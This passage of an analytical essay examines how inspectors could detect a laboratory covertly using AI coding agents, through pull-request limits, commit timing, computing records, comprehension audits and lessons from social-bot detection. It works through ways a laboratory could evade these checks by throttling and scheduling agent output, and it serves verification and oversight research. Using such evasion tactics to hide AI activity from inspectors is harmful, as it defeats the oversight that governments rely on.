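pull requests a month without setting it off. That is just over half of everything the laboratory submits. If the staff stopped writing code altogether and submitted only agents' work, the room would be 21,500.

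A lower limit leaves less room for undetected agent work but causes more false alarms, because human output varies from month to month. The next table assumes that a laboratory without agents averages 21 pull requests per person and that its monthly average follows a normal distribution. Both standard deviations in the table are invented.

| Limit per person | Room for agents each month | False alarms a year if the standard deviation is 3 | False alarms a year if it is 6 |
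|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 11,000 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 30 | 4,500 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 27 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

One false alarm a year is tolerable if it leads to a day of questions, but not if it leads to a public accusation between governments. The inspector could also keep a generous monthly limit and add a stricter one for the yearly average, which varies less. If the monthly standard deviation is 3 and the months are independent, the yearly average has a standard deviation of about 0.9. A yearly limit two of these standard deviations above 21 would leave room for only about 870 agent pull requests a month.

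But averaging doesn't correct an error in the assumed human rate of 21. If better tools or a new review policy had raised the true human rate to 24, the laboratory would fail the yearly test almost every time.

Hiding AI work below the limit is also harder than it looks from the arithmetic. If all 500 employees each submitted 22 pull requests a month that they hadn't written, all of them would have to keep the secret. Scher considers whistleblowers one of the most useful ways to uncover covert projects. He suggests rewarding them through a programme like the US securities regulator's, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

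A laboratory could limit the secret to 50 people, but each would then submit 220 extra pull requests a month, or 241 including their own. The average for the whole laboratory would still be 43, so the inspector should look at the busiest identities as well as the average.

### Other records and their weaknesses

The server's log of when it received each change can expose some false dates. But work scheduled to arrive during office hours does arrive then, so an accurate log would show the same misleading pattern. Scher suggests comparing a laboratory's records with outputs that inspectors can verify, such as product releases. If a feature reached customers before its code reached the repository, the code must have been stored somewhere else first.

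Limited review capacity does not necessarily cap the number of pull requests people approve. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. By the end, AI tools reviewed 84 per cent of pull requests, up from about 19 per cent. To estimate how much careful human review took place, an inspector should therefore count written comments instead of approvals.

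Evidence from public AI projects also suggests that work from very high-volume contributors is reviewed less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) singled out 42 accounts that had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter of the study period. The share of their pull requests reviewed by another person fell below 30 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for other contributors' pull requests without signs of AI. High volume doesn't prove that agents did the work, and the review rate for these accounts was already low, at about 50 per cent, in early 2024, before coding agents were common.

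Throttling would largely defeat this check. An identity that submits 43 pull requests a month can have at most 129 merged in a quarter, far fewer than 300. Among ordinary contributors, pull requests with signs of AI were somewhat less likely to receive a review, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor.

Staff attendance records have a similar problem, because door records and commits agree once agent work is committed only during office hours. They can still conflict when changes appear under the name of someone who is ill or on holiday, but absence from the office means little at a laboratory that allows remote work. Chan and colleagues propose a more direct measure, software that tracks how researchers divide their time between activities. If someone spent two hours a week on code but submitted as much as a full-time programmer, the mismatch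 would need explaining. Such software raises privacy concerns, and Chan and colleagues list its development as future work.

Computing records are harder to disguise than commit times, because an agent uses chips while it works, regardless of when its code enters the repository. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could shift a company's computing towards running models internally and raise the share of its research spending that goes to computing instead of wages. Both changes would still be visible if the company throttled its commits but left its agents running.

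The inspector would still struggle to convert computing use into an amount of work. At the company, for example, spending on Claude Code per developer rose twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. Usage logs can also be incomplete. Of the 113 developers there with no recorded use of the two main AI tools, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as written by AI.

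Computing that the inspector doesn't know about is a more serious gap. Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, partly because running a model takes relatively few chips. He cites an estimate by Barnett that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Larger experiments need many more chips, so a hidden cluster would be more useful for trying ideas than for proving they work at full scale.

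### Interviews about particular changes

An inspector can also ask people to explain the work submitted under their names. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent experts select a piece of research and question those responsible for it. The experts study the work before announcing their choice, then call a meeting at short notice. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. The experts can depart from their agenda if an answer sounds rehearsed.

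These interviews don't depend on when changes arrived or how large they were. If a share f of the work would fail an audit and failures are independent, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work would fail. If 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

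Throttling raises the number of interviews an inspector needs. Suppose interviews expose one in three of the agent-made changes they cover, an invented figure. If agents made just over half of all changes, as they could under the limit of 43, about 25 interviews would give a 99 per cent chance of exposing at least one agent-made change. If the laboratory cut the agents' share to 1 per cent, that would take about 1,400 interviews, but the laboratory would give up nearly all the output it hoped to gain.

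Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method has not been tested in the real world. One of their defences against cramming is to promise that nobody will be punished for a poor answer. An inspector enforcing an agreement could hardly promise that, so researchers would have more reason to prepare false answers.

Being able to explain code is also different from having written it. A researcher who supervised an agent closely may explain its code well, and someone who wrote an old change herself may have forgotten why she made it. Interviews are probably most useful where people have stopped reading what agents produce. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

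Because each record has gaps, the inspector learns most by comparing several. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found that most agents appear almost entirely in either pull requests or direct commits, so an inspector who counts only one of these will misjudge both the amount and the kind of agent work. Comparison also makes concealment harder. A laboratory can easily change its commit times alone, but making its code, reviews, computing records and employees' accounts agree takes far more effort and involves more people.

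### Experience with automated accounts on social media

Researchers who look for automated accounts on Twitter have spent longer dealing with imitation of human timing. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) described bots that posted at predetermined times and reproduced people's daily cycles and sudden spikes of activity. Even without such planning, bots that repost people's messages follow human rhythms with a lag, according to *Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model* (2018). That paper also describes hybrid accounts, where one person manages dozens of otherwise automated accounts, as extremely hard to detect. A researcher who directs several agents would create much the same difficulty.

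Timing became less useful for detecting Twitter bots as the bots improved. *Analyzing time series activity of Twitter political spambots* (2021) found that political spambots imitated human timing well enough to cast doubt on whether timing could still identify them. *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2021) also treated timing as weak evidence by itself, but kept it as one input among several because some automated accounts still post at extremely regular or irregular intervals.

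Some researchers responded by looking for groups of accounts. *RTbust* (2019) explains that bot developers adjust their accounts as soon as a new detector appears, so it searches for accounts that repost in step. An inspector could likewise look for identities whose changes repeatedly arrive together, which might happen if one queue fed them all. But coordination is less suspicious in a laboratory than among supposed strangers online, because colleagues share deadlines and respond to one another's code.

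An inspector has a big advantage over a researcher studying Twitter because she can demand internal records and question the people behind the accounts. But both have trouble measuring their failures, because they can't count the automated accounts that nobody has recognised. Horikawa and colleagues' human group, for instance, would include any well-hidden agent's commits. Published error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well detection works on agents whose owners are trying to hide them.

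### A cheap first screen or false assurance

The main reason to keep the statistics is that they are easy to produce. The laboratory already has the records, and an inspector with access to them can calculate every measure with ordinary software. The tests would catch a laboratory that made no effort to hide its agents, or employees who used agents against its rules. To evade them, a more careful laboratory would have to accept delays, limit its output or let more people into the secret. Even a weak signal can be worth having, as Scher argues about polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening but might prompt further investigation.

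Critics could reply that a clean result can mislead. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory is secretly using agents. Her screen flags 5 per cent of honest laboratories and 90 per cent of those that use agents without disguising the activity in their records. If that 90 per cent rate applies, a pass lowers her estimate to about 3 per cent. But if the laboratory throttles and schedules its agents so that the screen has only a 10 per cent chance of catching it, a pass lowers her estimate only to about 19 per cent.

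The result looks the same in both cases, so the inspector can't tell from the statistics which calculation applies. A laboratory with something to hide would probably know about the tests, so it is safer to assume the second. But governments might prefer the first, because it would give them a reason to skip expensive or politically awkward inspections. Bodkin and colleagues similarly warn that stable figures in their own measures of human attention are not evidence that people understand the work.

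The critics are right that a pass is weak evidence, but the tests can still be useful if inspectors let an alarm trigger further checks and don't cancel any because of a pass. Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random, partly to track trends. Random selection would also reach laboratories that had learned to stay below every limit. Those audits would cost the same with or without the tests, so the tests would save less money than their low price suggests.
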